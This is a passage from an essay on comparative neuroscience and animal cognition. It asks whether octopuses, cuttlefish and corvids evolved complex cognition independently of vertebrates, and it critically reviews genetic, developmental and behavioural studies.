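The last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates almost certainly lacked complex cognition. Its living descendants also include clams, flatworms, starfish and acorn worms, and if the ancestor had complex cognition, all of these lines would have had to lose it. Octopuses stand out even among molluscs. Lancaster puts their neuron count at roughly 500 million, the most of any invertebrate, and notes that not all molluscs share their abilities. Biologists dispute whether the ancestor had a brain and, if so, whether that brain contained a centre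 for learning that both lines later enlarged.

The best-known evidence for an inherited centre comes from a marine ragworm, *Platynereis dumerilii*. Ragworms are annelids, which are more closely related to octopuses than to humans. Like insects, they have mushroom bodies, paired brain structures that combine information from the senses, especially smell. Insects use these structures for learning. Tomer and colleagues (2010) mapped where many genes were active in the ragworm's developing brain, averaging images from many larvae to compare genes almost cell by cell. The combination of genes active where the mushroom bodies form closely resembled that in the developing mouse pallium. The researchers concluded that both structures descend from a sensory centre in the common ancestor.

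Wolff and Strausfeld (2016) went further and compared mushroom bodies with the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian pallium important for memory. They found similarities in how the neurons are arranged and in the proteins those neurons use to form memories. They inferred that the ancestor had an "executive brain" that could choose between actions based on experience.

This evidence is suggestive, but each kind of similarity could have another explanation. Genes that mark out the front of the head may be active in the same places in many animals whether or not their ancestor had a learning centre there. The memory proteins work similarly in many kinds of neuron, so two lineages that separately evolved a learning centre would probably both have used them. The combination found by Tomer and colleagues is harder to explain in these ways than a single gene would be, because it involves many genes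 in a matching layout.

A similar dispute about nerve cords began in 2007, according to *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026). That year, Denes and colleagues (including Jékely) studied the ragworm's trunk, where bands of cells activate the genes *Nk2*, *Pax6* and *Dlx* in order from the midline outwards. The spinal cord of a vertebrate embryo has nearly the same arrangement, and each band produces particular types of neuron. The match was so detailed that the arrangement seemed to have been inherited from a common ancestor with a centralised nervous system.

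Martín-Durán and colleagues (2018) looked for the pattern in several groups that earlier work had neglected, including brachiopods, ribbon worms, rotifers and the simple marine worms called xenacoelomorphs. None of the species they studied had it. The case hardest to reconcile with the inheritance theory is another annelid, *Owenia fusiformis*, which lacks the pattern even though its nerve cord is much like the ragworm's. If an annelid can build a nerve cord without these bands, the bands are weaker evidence that nerve cords share an origin. Martín-Durán and colleagues concluded that nerve cords had evolved several times. On this view, different lineages gathered a scattered net of neurons into cords using developmental genes they all had.

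Jokura and Jékely give a counter-argument, based partly on a reply by Detlev Arendt, who worked on both ragworm studies. "Diffuse" means only that a nervous system isn't centralised. The nerve nets of jellyfish, acorn worms and xenacoelomorphs are built in different ways, so they share no design that they could all have kept from a diffuse ancestor. But many centralised nervous systems resemble one another in the layout of their cell types. Jokura and Jékely also think centralisation may be older than bilaterians. Even *Hydra*, a tiny freshwater relative of jellyfish, has a ring of nerves around its mouth, and in the nineteenth century the embryologist Francis Balfour suggested that stretching such a ring lengthwise could have produced a pair of nerve cords.

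The two disputes are partly separate because Martín-Durán and colleagues studied the trunk, while Tomer and colleagues studied the head. The ancestor could therefore have had a small brain and no nerve cord. That seems a reasonable guess, and Lancaster also places the first centralised nervous system in this ancestor. But nobody has found a fossil of this ancestor, and if living worms lack a gene pattern, their ancestors may never have had it or may have had it and lost it.

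If nerve cords evolved several times, centralisation was not a hard step. If the human–octopus ancestor was already centralised, the octopus is no evidence of how hard that step was. But Jokura and Jékely report that xenacoelomorphs probably condensed their nerves into bundles several times, and that some later became more diffuse again. Box jellyfish, whose lineage split off before the human–octopus ancestor, have four sensory centres joined by a ring nerve, each with six eyes and a tangle of nerve connections. Unless all of this traces back to one even older centralised ancestor, as Balfour's idea would allow, animals seem to evolve centralised nervous systems fairly readily.

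A learning centre in the ancestor would be a more serious complication. The octopus would then be good evidence about how hard it was to evolve complex cognition from a small learning centre, but no evidence about how hard it was to evolve the centre itself. Simple associative learning could still have been the unlikely step. Most of the growth in neurons, however, would still have come after the lineages separated.

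### Whether neurons evolved once or twice

Comb jellies (ctenophores) may have evolved nervous systems independently of other animals, which would contradict Shulman and Bostrom's caveat that nervous systems evolved only once. Comb jellies are transparent marine predators that swim by beating rows of hairs. They resemble jellyfish but are not closely related to them.

In most animals, each neuron is a separate cell that passes signals to others across small gaps or through tiny channels. But in the nerve net that covers a young comb jelly's body, the neurons have merged. Jokura and Jékely describe the net as a syncytium, a continuous network with many nuclei and no membranes dividing it into cells, and injected dye suggests that the whole net is one such unit. Lancaster takes this as a sign that comb jellies probably evolved their nervous system independently.

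That inference isn't very strong by itself. The inner nerve net of a small *Hydra* contains 20 neurons, and electron microscopy found no chemical synapses between them. They meet instead at interlocking protrusions called neuronal handshakes. Yet few people think *Hydra* evolved neurons separately from us, so nerve nets that share an origin can end up wired very differently. Comb jellies also have ordinary chemical synapses where their nerve nets connect to other kinds of cell.

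Better evidence might come from the order in which the main animal groups split off. Sponges and placozoans, which are tiny flat animals, have no neurons. If sponges branched off first, neurons could easily have evolved once, after that split. If comb jellies branched off first, either the ancestor of all animals had neurons and both sponges and placozoans lost them, or neurons evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in the line leading to jellyfish and bilaterians. That order would make two origins more likely but wouldn't prove them.

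Biologists have been changing their minds about which animal lineage branched off first since 2008, when Dunn and colleagues compared 150 genes across 77 species and unexpectedly found comb jellies at the base of the tree. A different dataset soon put sponges back there. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, say that every new dataset has supported either tree, depending on which species researchers include and how they model protein change.

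In 2023, Schultz and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing chromosomes instead of gene sequences. Certain groups of genes sit on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in the single-celled relatives of animals, but share a chromosome in sponges, jellyfish and bilaterians. Once two chromosomes fuse and their genes mix, the genes are very unlikely to separate again into the original sets. The fusions therefore seemed to group sponges with all other animals except comb jellies. *The Chromosome-level Genome of the Ctenophore Mnemiopsis leidyi*, from 2025, described the debate as "recently settled" on this basis.

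*Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* (Copley 2025) soon reopened the question by arguing that the chromosome analysis overstated its statistical significance. To estimate how often genes would be grouped by chance, Schultz and colleagues shuffled the genes of every species at random, as if all the species were equally unrelated. Copley points out that adding a species with exactly the same gene order as one already in the data would contribute no new information, but shuffling it separately would make every real grouping look less likely to be chance. He instead tested the animal groupings against a shuffled single-celled relative, and only two of the proposed fusions passed this test with one such relative and three with another. In the two that passed with both, the genes from the fused chromosomes have not mixed much in the sponge, so they are poor examples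 of an irreversible change.

In November 2025, Steenwyk and King published a paper in *Science* that placed sponges as the first branch of the animal tree, using a method for choosing the most informative genes. Dunn and colleagues found errors in it, and Steenwyk and King asked for a retraction, which the journal published in February 2026. According to the notice by Thorp (2026), *Retraction of Research Article*, the dataset had unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores, and the software couldn't properly handle trees with collapsed branching points. King had told Scientific American that the field had fallen into a back and forth, with each new result presented as the answer.

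Spang and Pisani consider the debate "far from closed". Pisani has long been on the sponge side, but their summary seems fair, since the most recent major result for sponges has been retracted and the one for comb jellies has drawn serious criticism from Copley. Neither problem is evidence for the opposing view.

Another approach is to compare the cells directly. In *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores*, Bobkov, Vargas and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical currents from the muscle cells of the comb jelly *Mnemiopsis*. They chose muscle cells because these are easier to isolate than neurons and also fire electrical impulses. The cells had sodium, calcium and potassium channels much like those that produce nerve impulses in other animals, with sodium channels that opened and closed quickly and began to open at similar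 voltages. Bobkov and colleagues conclude that the nerve and muscle cells of all these animals descend from an electrically excitable cell in their common ancestor, even if comb jellies branched off first.

This makes two origins from scratch less likely, but an excitable cell is not necessarily a neuron. Some single-celled relatives of animals also have voltage-gated sodium channels, so the channels are older than nervous systems. Both lineages might have inherited an excitable cell and separately turned it into neurons. Jokura and Jékely leave open whether comb jellies evolved their nervous system independently, and the question should probably stay open.

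A second origin of neurons, in comb jellies, would considerably weaken Shulman and Bostrom's caveat. Comb jellies are not our ancestors, so it would be evidence that neurons did not need extreme luck to evolve, just as octopuses are evidence that complex cognition did not. It would not show how likely the shared excitable cell, or animals themselves, were to evolve.

A separate origin of neurons in comb jellies would also not resolve Shulman's worry that our ancestors' nervous system was unusually easy to extend. Comb jellies have had as long as bilaterians to evolve, and none is known to have complex cognition. If neurons evolved twice and only one origin led to brains like those of octopuses and crows, that would slightly support his worry. There are other explanations, such as the comb jellies' way of life, and two cases are too few to distinguish them. If neurons evolved only once, that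 isn't much evidence that they were hard to evolve, because the first animals with neurons may have left little opportunity for anything else to evolve them.

### Eyes, opsins and PAX6

The eyes of octopuses and humans are a well-studied case of deep homology. Both have an iris, a lens and a retina in a round chamber. Their last common ancestor had nothing like this, and differences in detail show that the eyes evolved differently in the two lineages. The light-detecting cells face the incoming light in octopuses but away from it in humans, whose nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which causes the blind spot. The two eyes also use different types of light-detecting cell, and their lenses consist largely of different proteins. Those in octopuses evolved from an enzyme that removes toxins, while those in vertebrates evolved from, among others, a protein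 that protects cells from heat.

Yet both eyes depend on opsins and on *PAX6*, a gene that works even when moved between very distant species. In 1995 Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated the mouse version of *PAX6* in parts of fruit fly larvae that would become legs, wings and antennae, and extra eyes grew there. These eyes had many small lenses, like normal fly eyes, because the mouse gene only started eye development and the fly's own genes directed the rest.

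A cautious reading of results like this is that the ancestor had light-sensitive cells, perhaps with some pigment, and used *PAX6* somewhere in making them. Walter Gehring went further and concluded that all eyes descend from one simple eye. But *PAX6* has other functions, including marking one of the bands in the ragworm's developing nerve cord, so its presence in two organs doesn't prove that the organs were once the same. Octopus and human eyes evolved independently, although some of their parts have a common origin.

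Shared parts like these could be the lucky step in the rare-ancestor hypothesis. If opsins appeared on only one planet in a billion, a biologist on that planet could count 40 separate origins of eyes and still be badly wrong to expect eyes on other planets. For complex cognition, the equivalent of opsins might be a rare type of synapse, or a rare way of adjusting the strength of connections, in the common ancestor of humans and octopuses.

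A lineage that does the same job with different parts could count against the rare-ancestor hypothesis. For example, very different proteins can make a good lens, so evolving one did not depend on the luck of inheriting a particular protein. Box jellyfish also have camera-like eyes with lenses, but they build them using a related gene, *PaxB*, in place of *PAX6*. *PAX6* itself was therefore probably not essential to evolving eyes. Jellyfish do use opsins, however, so they can't rule out the possibility that eyes depended on the luck of inheriting those. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, they would provide the same kind of evidence against the hypothesis for neurons.

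No such replacement is known for the parts of the brain that octopuses and vertebrates both inherited. Both groups use synapses, many of the same chemical transmitters and many of the same proteins for strengthening connections. These parts are made from ordinary cellular components, which is some reason to think they were common or easy to evolve. But that reason comes from biochemistry, and convergence among bilaterians does not strengthen it.

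### What octopuses added to the genome

Albertin and colleagues (2015) sequenced the genome of the California two-spot octopus, which makes it possible to look for changes that came after the split. Some biologists had suspected that cephalopods became complex by duplicating their whole genome, as early vertebrates had done, because duplication creates a spare copy of every gene, and the spare copies can take on new functions. Albertin and colleagues found no sign of such a duplication. Most octopus gene families are about as large as those of other invertebrates, but a few are much larger.

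One exception is the protocadherins, proteins on the surface of neurons that stick to matching proteins on other cells. In mammals they help neurons tell their own branches from those of their neighbours, which matters when many neurons must connect correctly in a small space. Albertin and colleagues found 168 protocadherin genes in the octopus, about ten times as many as in other invertebrates and more than twice as many as in mammals. The genes are especially active in nervous tissue. Their sequences indicate that octopuses and squid expanded the family separately, after their lineages split.

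Vertebrates, octopuses and squid each inherited a modest set of protocadherin genes, and each lineage then added many more independently. This is good evidence that the octopus's brain is not simply a larger version of something it shares with us, since at least some of its wiring depends on genes that arose in its own lineage. But if protocadherins were unusually suited to wiring large brains, all three lineages inherited that lucky advantage from the same ancestor.

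Zolotarov and colleagues (2022) found a clearer case of invention in octopus microRNAs, short pieces of RNA that bind to a gene's messages and reduce how much protein the cell makes from them. They had collected RNA from 18 tissues of the common octopus because octopuses and their relatives edit the RNA messages in their nervous tissue unusually heavily, but much of the editing was in places where it seemed unlikely to matter. Octopuses have gained about 90 new families of microRNA since their last common ancestor with oysters, while oysters have gained five. The only comparable expansions known in animals are in vertebrates.

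Most of the new microRNAs are active in the nervous system or during development. Evolution has also preserved many of the sites they bind to, which suggests that the microRNAs are useful. They arose long after the split from vertebrates, so octopuses didn't inherit them from the ancestor they share with us. Both lineages did inherit the much older cellular machinery that processes microRNAs. Here too, octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved different new components for an old system.

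Zolotarov and colleagues propose that microRNAs are closely linked to the evolution of complex brains. This is plausible because the number of microRNAs increased greatly in each of the two groups with the largest brains, but a correlation across so few groups is weak evidence of cause. A larger nervous system with more cell types might need more microRNAs to function, which would make them a consequence of a complex brain. Nobody has yet shown that removing the new microRNAs or the extra protocadherins makes an octopus worse at learning or solving problems.

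## Behavioural experiments on octopuses and cuttlefish

Even if the octopus's brain evolved separately from ours, premise 4 holds only if its abilities also resemble those from which human-level intelligence developed. Most of the relevant experiments used the common octopus (*Octopus vulgaris*) or the common cuttlefish (*Sepia officinalis*), often with fewer than ten animals.

Anecdotes about cephalopods are also very common. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022) warn in *Cephalopod Behavior* that people sometimes misinterpret what cephalopods do by reading human motives into it. Alexandra Schnell, a psychologist at Cambridge, gives a good example in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows*. A cuttlefish called Franklin squirted water at her in the mornings, but never in the evenings, when Schnell came only to bring dinner. Franklin might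 have been holding back in the evenings, or might just have learned which visits brought food. Both explanations fit the story, but it was what gave Schnell the idea of testing self-control.

### Waiting for better food

Schnell's team adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Each cuttlefish saw two clear chambers. One held a piece of king prawn that it could eat immediately. The other held a live grass shrimp, which it preferred but could have only if it waited and left the prawn alone. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in 10-second steps. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021) reports that all six cuttlefish waited, and that the longest delays they tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Two others refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence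 by snubbing sub-standard snacks*.

When the team paired the prawn with a shrimp that the cuttlefish could never get, they took the prawn, according to Hakai Magazine's *Clever Cuttlefish Have Passed the Marshmallow Test*. This shows that they still wanted prawn and that training had not simply taught them to wait whenever they saw a shrimp. But they could have learned a separate response to each setup, without any general ability to resist temptation. Waiting may also come more easily to cuttlefish than to rats or pigeons, which can hold out for only a few seconds, because cuttlefish spend long periods motionless in camouflage between short bouts of hunting.

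The same cuttlefish learned to find food at either a dark grey or a white marker, then had to switch when the food moved to the other one. Those that learned faster had also waited longer. With only six animals, one or two could produce that pattern, and a calmer cuttlefish might do better at both tasks. Schnell told Live Science (*Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*) that linking self-control to intelligence would require other tests, such as tests of spatial memory and of knowing that a hidden object still exists.

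### What, where and how long ago

Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own past. Cuttlefish can't report whether they relive an event, so psychologists look for "episodic-like" memory, which combines what happened, where, and how long ago.

*Evidence of episodic-like memory in cuttlefish* (2013), by Christelle Jozet-Alves, Marion Bertin and Nicola Clayton, presents evidence that cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and when. The cuttlefish learned that crab was available again an hour after a meal, but that shrimp, which they preferred, took three hours to return. The researchers then offered the two foods at new places in the tank. The cuttlefish almost always went back to where the crab had been after one hour, and to where the shrimp had been after three. According to National Geographic's *Cuttlefish Remember What, Where and When They Ate*, the study used only three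 cuttlefish, though all three behaved alike.

Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, ran a similar test on six cuttlefish aged 10 months and six aged 22 months, which is close to the end of their lives. Both groups passed, and the older animals did so in fewer days. The feeding places changed every day, so the cuttlefish could not pass by habitually visiting one spot. The researchers put food in the water only after a cuttlefish had chosen, so it couldn't find the right place by sight or smell.

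These controls don't exclude a simple way of judging time. If the memory of eating shrimp fades steadily, or the appetite for shrimp steadily recovers, a cuttlefish could learn to return to the shrimp's location once that change had gone far enough. It would be using information about what it ate, where and when without recalling the meal as an event. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* (Kandimalla, 2025) reproduced the behaviour on a computer with what it describes as a parsimonious model of episodic memory. Passing the test may therefore not require a complex mechanism, although a simulation can't show which mechanism real cuttlefish use.

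In a separate experiment by Schnell and colleagues, food appeared at three places in turn, at three-hour intervals. The cuttlefish could have learned either the order or the time of day. When the researchers skipped the first feed, or the first two, most of the cuttlefish went to the place where food was due at that time. Skipping feeds was a good control because an animal following the order would have gone to the first place.

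Another approach is to test whether an animal remembers how it acquired a memory. Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020), in *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, trained nine cuttlefish to approach one panel after seeing a crab in a glass tube, another after smelling crab in the water, and a third after neither. Training took 56 trials on average. The researchers then added a delay before presenting the panels. All nine cuttlefish chose correctly after one hour, and most after three. But when a shrimp replaced the crab, only five chose correctly after one hour and three after three hours, about what guessing would produce. What they had learned apparently applied only to the sight and smell of crab.

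In a second experiment, six cuttlefish, five of them from the first group, trained with fish, crabs and shrimp. This time the five that completed it all chose correctly for an unfamiliar item, even after three hours. If each made a single guess between two panels, all five would be right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but not strong. Billard and colleagues also point out that the cuttlefish might have chosen whichever panel matched the sense they had used most recently. They propose showing the animal one item and letting it smell another, then testing its memory of either. *False memories in cuttlefish*, from 2024, looked for errors that would suggest cuttlefish rebuild a memory from separately stored parts, as people do. It reported signs of false visual memories but not of false memories of smells.

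### The octopuses that failed

Octopuses did much worse on the what-where-when test. Poncet, Desnous and colleagues, in *Unruly octopuses are the rule* (2022), gave seven common octopuses a version with two opaque pots. Each octopus first had to learn when each food came back, while the pots stayed in the same places. To pass, it had to make eight correct choices in ten consecutive trials. None of the first three managed this in 40 trials, so the researchers gave the next four up to 80. Only one, Teddy, passed, after 43 trials. She then took the full test, in which the pots moved every day, and reached the required ten correct choices out of twelve in 21 trials.

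Even Teddy's success is less secure than it looks. An animal choosing at random would get eight out of ten right at some point in about half of all 40-trial runs and about three-quarters of 80-trial runs. One pass among seven octopuses in training is therefore no evidence that any of them learned the delays. The full test was stricter, but an animal that was guessing would still pass it within 21 trials about 8% of the time. The cuttlefish tested in 2013 met the same training standard in about 21 trials on average, whereas guessing would take more than 50. Their results are more convincing because the animals passed quickly and consistently.

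The other six octopuses varied in their choices. One preferred the risky pot, which held the better food only half the time, while another avoided it. A third, Pipoune, preferred it for the first 20 trials and avoided it for the next 20. Overall, they tended to return to a pot that had just rewarded them. The psychologist Jennifer Mather has seen wild octopuses do the opposite, staying away for days from places where they had found food.

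Poncet and colleagues suggest that octopuses rarely need to track time, because they eat many animals that stay put, such as clams. Octopuses may also have trouble telling one hour from three. Failing this test doesn't show that an animal is unintelligent. Rhesus monkeys have also failed to use elapsed time, though they can remember the order of events. Schnell and colleagues cite one study that found what-where-when memory in great apes and another that found no evidence of it.

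### Puzzles and reversals

Octopuses have done better in experiments with objects they can handle. In an early experiment by Graziano Fiorito and colleagues, they learned to remove the plug from a glass jar containing a crab. They may have learned this by trial and error, or by coming to respond to the plug in a certain way, so researchers wanted a problem that changed as the animal mastered it.

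Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, built a puzzle that worked against an octopus's usual response to an object, which is to grab it and pull. They trained seven common octopuses to open an L-shaped container with shrimp inside. They then put one leg of the L through a tight hole in a clear partition, so that the octopus could get the container only by pulling less and levering the corner through. Later they made the partition opaque, then turned the container upside down, and finally presented it in four orientations in random order.

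All seven octopuses mastered every stage. After the container was turned over, five met the standard of 80% success on the first day, and six did so on the first day of random orientations. They were about equally successful with all four orientations, including those they had never practised. A fixed sequence of movements can't explain this, but trying one direction after another until one worked can, and it would also make the orientations about equally easy.

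Richter and colleagues conclude that the octopuses went beyond trial and error, because performance differed between animals and tasks. This is inconsistent with their statement that the octopuses very likely used trial and error at the final stage. Trial and error seems the better explanation. Animals differ in persistence and strength, so differences in their performance don't show that they understood the problem, and most of the octopuses were slower on the first trial after each change. Recording whether an octopus's first push went the right way would be a better test of understanding.

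The octopuses also differed in what they found hard. One passed the opening task in four days but needed 24 to get the container through the hole, while another needed 16 days for the first task and at most seven for the second. Temperament may explain part of this. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* (Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues, 2023) analysed tests of 54 octopuses, an unusually large sample. The animals had to get a crab out of a clear box with three plugs, one to pull, one to unscrew and one to slide. Octopuses that were more attracted to new objects approached the box sooner and were more likely to open it, but they didn't open it any faster. The season and place of capture also affected their behaviour. A sample of seven caught at the same place and time could therefore give a misleading picture of the species.

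Reversal learning is a more standard test of flexibility. An animal learns that one of two options brings food, and then the experimenter switches them, usually several times. In *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus* (2017), Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues thought earlier successes with octopuses might be due to extra training after each switch, strong punishment or unintended cues from the experimenter. They removed these factors and trained four octopuses with images on a monitor. One completed four reversals and made fewer errors as it went on, another completed one, and two completed none.

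The group's later experiment, *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus* (2021), only required the octopuses to choose left or right. With food rewards alone, most didn't learn even the original task. When the researchers added a visual signal for wrong choices, the octopuses learned it within a few sessions, then completed several reversals with fewer and fewer errors. The failures evidently depended on the training method, and the same may be true of other tests that octopuses fail. Cuttlefish can learn reversals too. In a maze experiment described in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, two cuttlefish were almost perfect by the sixth reversal.

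An animal can improve at reversals by learning to repeat a choice that was rewarded and change one that wasn't. None of these experiments rules out this strategy, which is simpler than understanding that the experimenter has switched the options. Using it is still flexible learning, because the animal has to give up a response that used to work.

### Learning by watching

In 1992 Fiorito and Pietro Scotto reported that octopuses could learn from one another, which was surprising in an animal that lives alone. They trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one. Untrained octopuses watched from the next tank and, when later given both balls, usually attacked the colour they had seen the other octopus attack. The observers learned faster than the trained octopuses had, and without being rewarded.

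Boal (1996) describes the dispute that followed in *Science*. Critics suggested that the observers had shown only stimulus enhancement, meaning that another octopus's attack had drawn their attention to one ball. An octopus could then attack that ball without learning anything about what the attack achieves. A test that offers a choice between two balls can't rule this out. In a better design, the demonstrators would open the same object in two different ways, and the experimenters would check which way the observers used.

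Boal (2000) tested for observational learning in cuttlefish, which get better at avoiding a crab's pincers after their first attack. *Observational learning in octopuses*, a discussion on the cephalopod forum TONMO, summarizes the results. Cuttlefish that had watched others catch crabs avoided being pinched on their own first attempt, but so did those that had watched others ignore the crabs and those that had only smelled crab, so exposure to crabs was enough. The species and task were different, so this doesn't refute the 1992 result, but it shows how easily researchers could mistake the effect of exposure for learning by observation without these controls.

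The 54 octopuses studied by Dissegna and colleagues also watched a trained octopus open a black box and then tried to open it themselves. Because the aim was to compare individuals, there was no control group without a demonstrator to show how much watching had helped. The evidence that octopuses learn socially is suggestive, but none of it shows one octopus improving on what it learned from another.

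### Coconut shells and planning

The best-known case of tool use in octopuses was observed in the wild. In *Defensive tool use in a coconut-carrying octopus* (2009), Julian Finn and colleagues described veined octopuses (*Amphioctopus marginatus*) on the sea floor off Indonesia. Some of them stacked discarded halves of coconut shell, carried them under their bodies with a stiff walk, and later used them as a shelter. The shells slow an octopus down and protect it very little while it carries them, so Finn and colleagues argued that it carries them for later use.

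An octopus that carries shells might be planning, or it might have an inherited tendency to pick up and keep anything that makes a good shelter, much as a hermit crab carries a shell. These observations don't show which, because nobody controlled what the octopuses had experienced or what they would find at their destination. An experimenter could let octopuses learn that one part of a tank has shelter and another has none, then test whether they carry shells only to the part without shelter.

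Cuttlefish have come closer to passing a controlled test of planning. Poncet and colleagues cite an experiment in which cuttlefish ate less crab during the day when shrimp reliably came in the evening, and became less selective when the shrimp supply was unpredictable. Because the schedule repeated daily, ordinary learning about mealtimes could explain this behaviour. *Time in mind*, a review by Pendleton and Clayton (2026), describes a stricter standard proposed by the psychologist Endel Tulving. An animal must remember a particular past event and act now to meet a need that will arise in a different place or context. None of the experiments described here meets that standard. Pendleton and Clayton still think that some elements of the ability to think about past and future probably evolved convergently, though they leave the evolutionary path open.

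### How much of premise 4 cephalopods can support

Octopuses and cuttlefish can clearly learn flexibly, and cuttlefish can remember useful details for hours and wait for better food. Small samples matter less here than in a medical trial, because finding an ability in a few animals is enough to show that evolution can produce it, as long as they didn't succeed by luck. It is much less certain whether cephalopods reason about causes or plan for distant needs, because every result suggesting they do has a simpler explanation that the experiments don't rule out.

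The abilities supported by good evidence are also not rare among vertebrates. Schnell and colleagues list rats, voles and zebrafish among the animals that have passed what-where-when tests, so passing one doesn't show that cuttlefish match apes. Waiting two minutes for food is more unusual, but the way cuttlefish hunt may partly explain it.

The earlier ratio of 26,000 to 1 against the vertebrate hypothesis, which was based on invented numbers, rests on the assumption that octopuses have complex cognition. If there were a 10% chance that some invertebrate would perform this well even if none had evolved the relevant kind of cognition, the ratio would drop to about 3 to 1. With a 30% chance, it would be less than 2 to 1. For causal reasoning and planning, a chance between 10% and 30% seems fair. For flexible learning and memory, which many different experiments support, 1% seems more reasonable,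 and the ratio would be about 27 to 1.

Cephalopods therefore support the first part of premise 4 fairly well. They show that evolving flexible learning from a wormlike ancestor probably didn't require a rare piece of luck on the vertebrate line. They are much weaker evidence about the later step from flexible learning to the reasoning of an ape. Comparing crows with apes can test that step, as long as its difficult parts evolved after the bird and mammal lines split. Neither cephalopods nor crows can rule out a lucky change in early vertebrates that wasn't needed for flexible learning but later made reasoning possible.

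## Behavioural experiments comparing corvids with primates

*The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) argued that corvids and apes had separately evolved similar levels of intelligence. *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes* (Seed, Emery and Clayton, 2009) reviewed the evidence. Corvids, like apes, have large brains for their body size, and some of them make tools and form alliances. Western scrub-jays remember which foods they hid, where and how long ago, so they can recover perishable food before it spoils.

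Seed and colleagues compare the intelligence of corvids and apes to wings. Birds, bats and pterosaurs all evolved wings from forelimbs, but a bird's wing uses all the bones of the limb, a bat's stretches over four long fingers and a pterosaur's over one. Dissection shows that these different structures do the same job. Researchers can't observe thought so directly, so when a crow and a chimpanzee solve the same problem, it is hard to tell whether they solved it the same way. Seed and colleagues thought there was evidence that corvids and apes solve problems with similar speed and flexibility, but that researchers knew much less about how they do it.

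Researchers also tend to define animal intelligence by exclusion, as behaviour that neither inherited routines nor simple conditioning seems able to explain. A claim of intelligence can therefore fail when someone finds a better explanation of either kind. Even Betty, the New Caledonian crow that bent a wire into a hook, has looked less exceptional since 2016, when Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught crows of her species bend plant stems when they make tools.

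### Ravens on tests designed for apes

Most corvid experiments test one ability in one species, which makes comparison with apes difficult. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues had designed to compare young children with chimpanzees and orangutans. Eight hand-raised ravens took nine physical and six social tests at the ages of 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one stopped cooperating in the second round. In one test, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and then swapped the cups. In another, the experimenter shook an empty cup, and the raven had to work out from the silence that the food was in the other one.

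Pika and colleagues concluded that the ravens were on a par with the apes in everything except spatial skills, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. The species clearly differed overall (P < 0.001). The evidence that the gap depended on the type of test fell just short of the usual threshold (P = 0.059), although they call it significant. Their model's coefficients imply that a chimpanzee's odds of choosing correctly were about 4.5 times a raven's on spatial tests, and between 1.3 and 1.7 times a raven's on the other four types. With only eight ravens, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but the sample is also too small to show that there is no difference.

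It is less clear what matching an ape on this battery means. Other researchers found that macaques and baboons did largely as well on it as apes, so a raven that matches a chimpanzee may be doing no better than a monkey would. Four species of parrot performed at about chance level on every type of test, although parrots do well in many other experiments. The ravens may have outscored the parrots partly because they knew their testers, who had raised them. The ravens' poor spatial scores may also understate their ability, because ravens depend on finding food they have hidden. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food.

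### Working memory and self-control

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while an animal uses it, and in people it holds about four items. In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Balakhonov and Rose (2017) tested two carrion crows on a task that other researchers had used with monkeys. A crow saw between two and five coloured squares, which vanished briefly and came back, and it had to peck the one that had changed colour. After about ten months of training, the crows averaged 681 trials a day for ten days and were right about 95% of the time with two squares, 82% with three, 76% with four and 57% with five. Balakhonov and Rose estimated from the four-square trials that the crows could hold about three items, which is within the range for monkeys and healthy humans.

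Probably the best-matched comparison of a corvid with a primate is a test in which crows and monkeys saw two displays of coloured squares and had to pick out the square that had changed. The colours varied, so a crow couldn't succeed by learning a fixed response to one picture. In both species, extra squares made the task harder mainly when they were on the same side as the one that changed, which suggests that each half of the brain has its own limit on how many squares it can remember. The crows did better than the monkeys with few squares but got worse more abruptly with many. The crows could also look over the second display before pecking, while the monkeys had to answer with a single eye movement.

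Estimates like these depend heavily on the task. Other experiments put the capacity of rhesus monkeys at about two items and that of pigeons at one or two. If crows, monkeys and people can all hold about four, capacity can't distinguish people from monkeys. The result shows that crows have about as much of one component of complex cognition as primates do.

The widest comparison of self-control is *The Evolution of Self-Control* by Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014), who tested 36 species. In one of their two tests, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to keep going to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food it could now see. Species with larger brains generally did better. But when Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows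 in 2016, all three did about as well as great apes, whose brains are many times larger.

In MacLean's other test, the animal watched a person move food from a familiar hiding place to a new one, and had to resist searching the old place. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2016) found that New Caledonian crows were more likely to pass after being trained to follow food moved by a human hand. An animal can therefore fail this test because it has trouble following food moved by hand, and the same could be true of the ravens in the test with swapped cups.

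Going round a tube is also a fairly basic kind of self-control. In *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) consider it less demanding than delaying gratification, which the cuttlefish did when they waited for live shrimp. Researchers have tested only a few corvid species on delayed gratification, using several different tasks, so it is too early to say how corvids compare with apes.

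### The ravens that chose a tool for later

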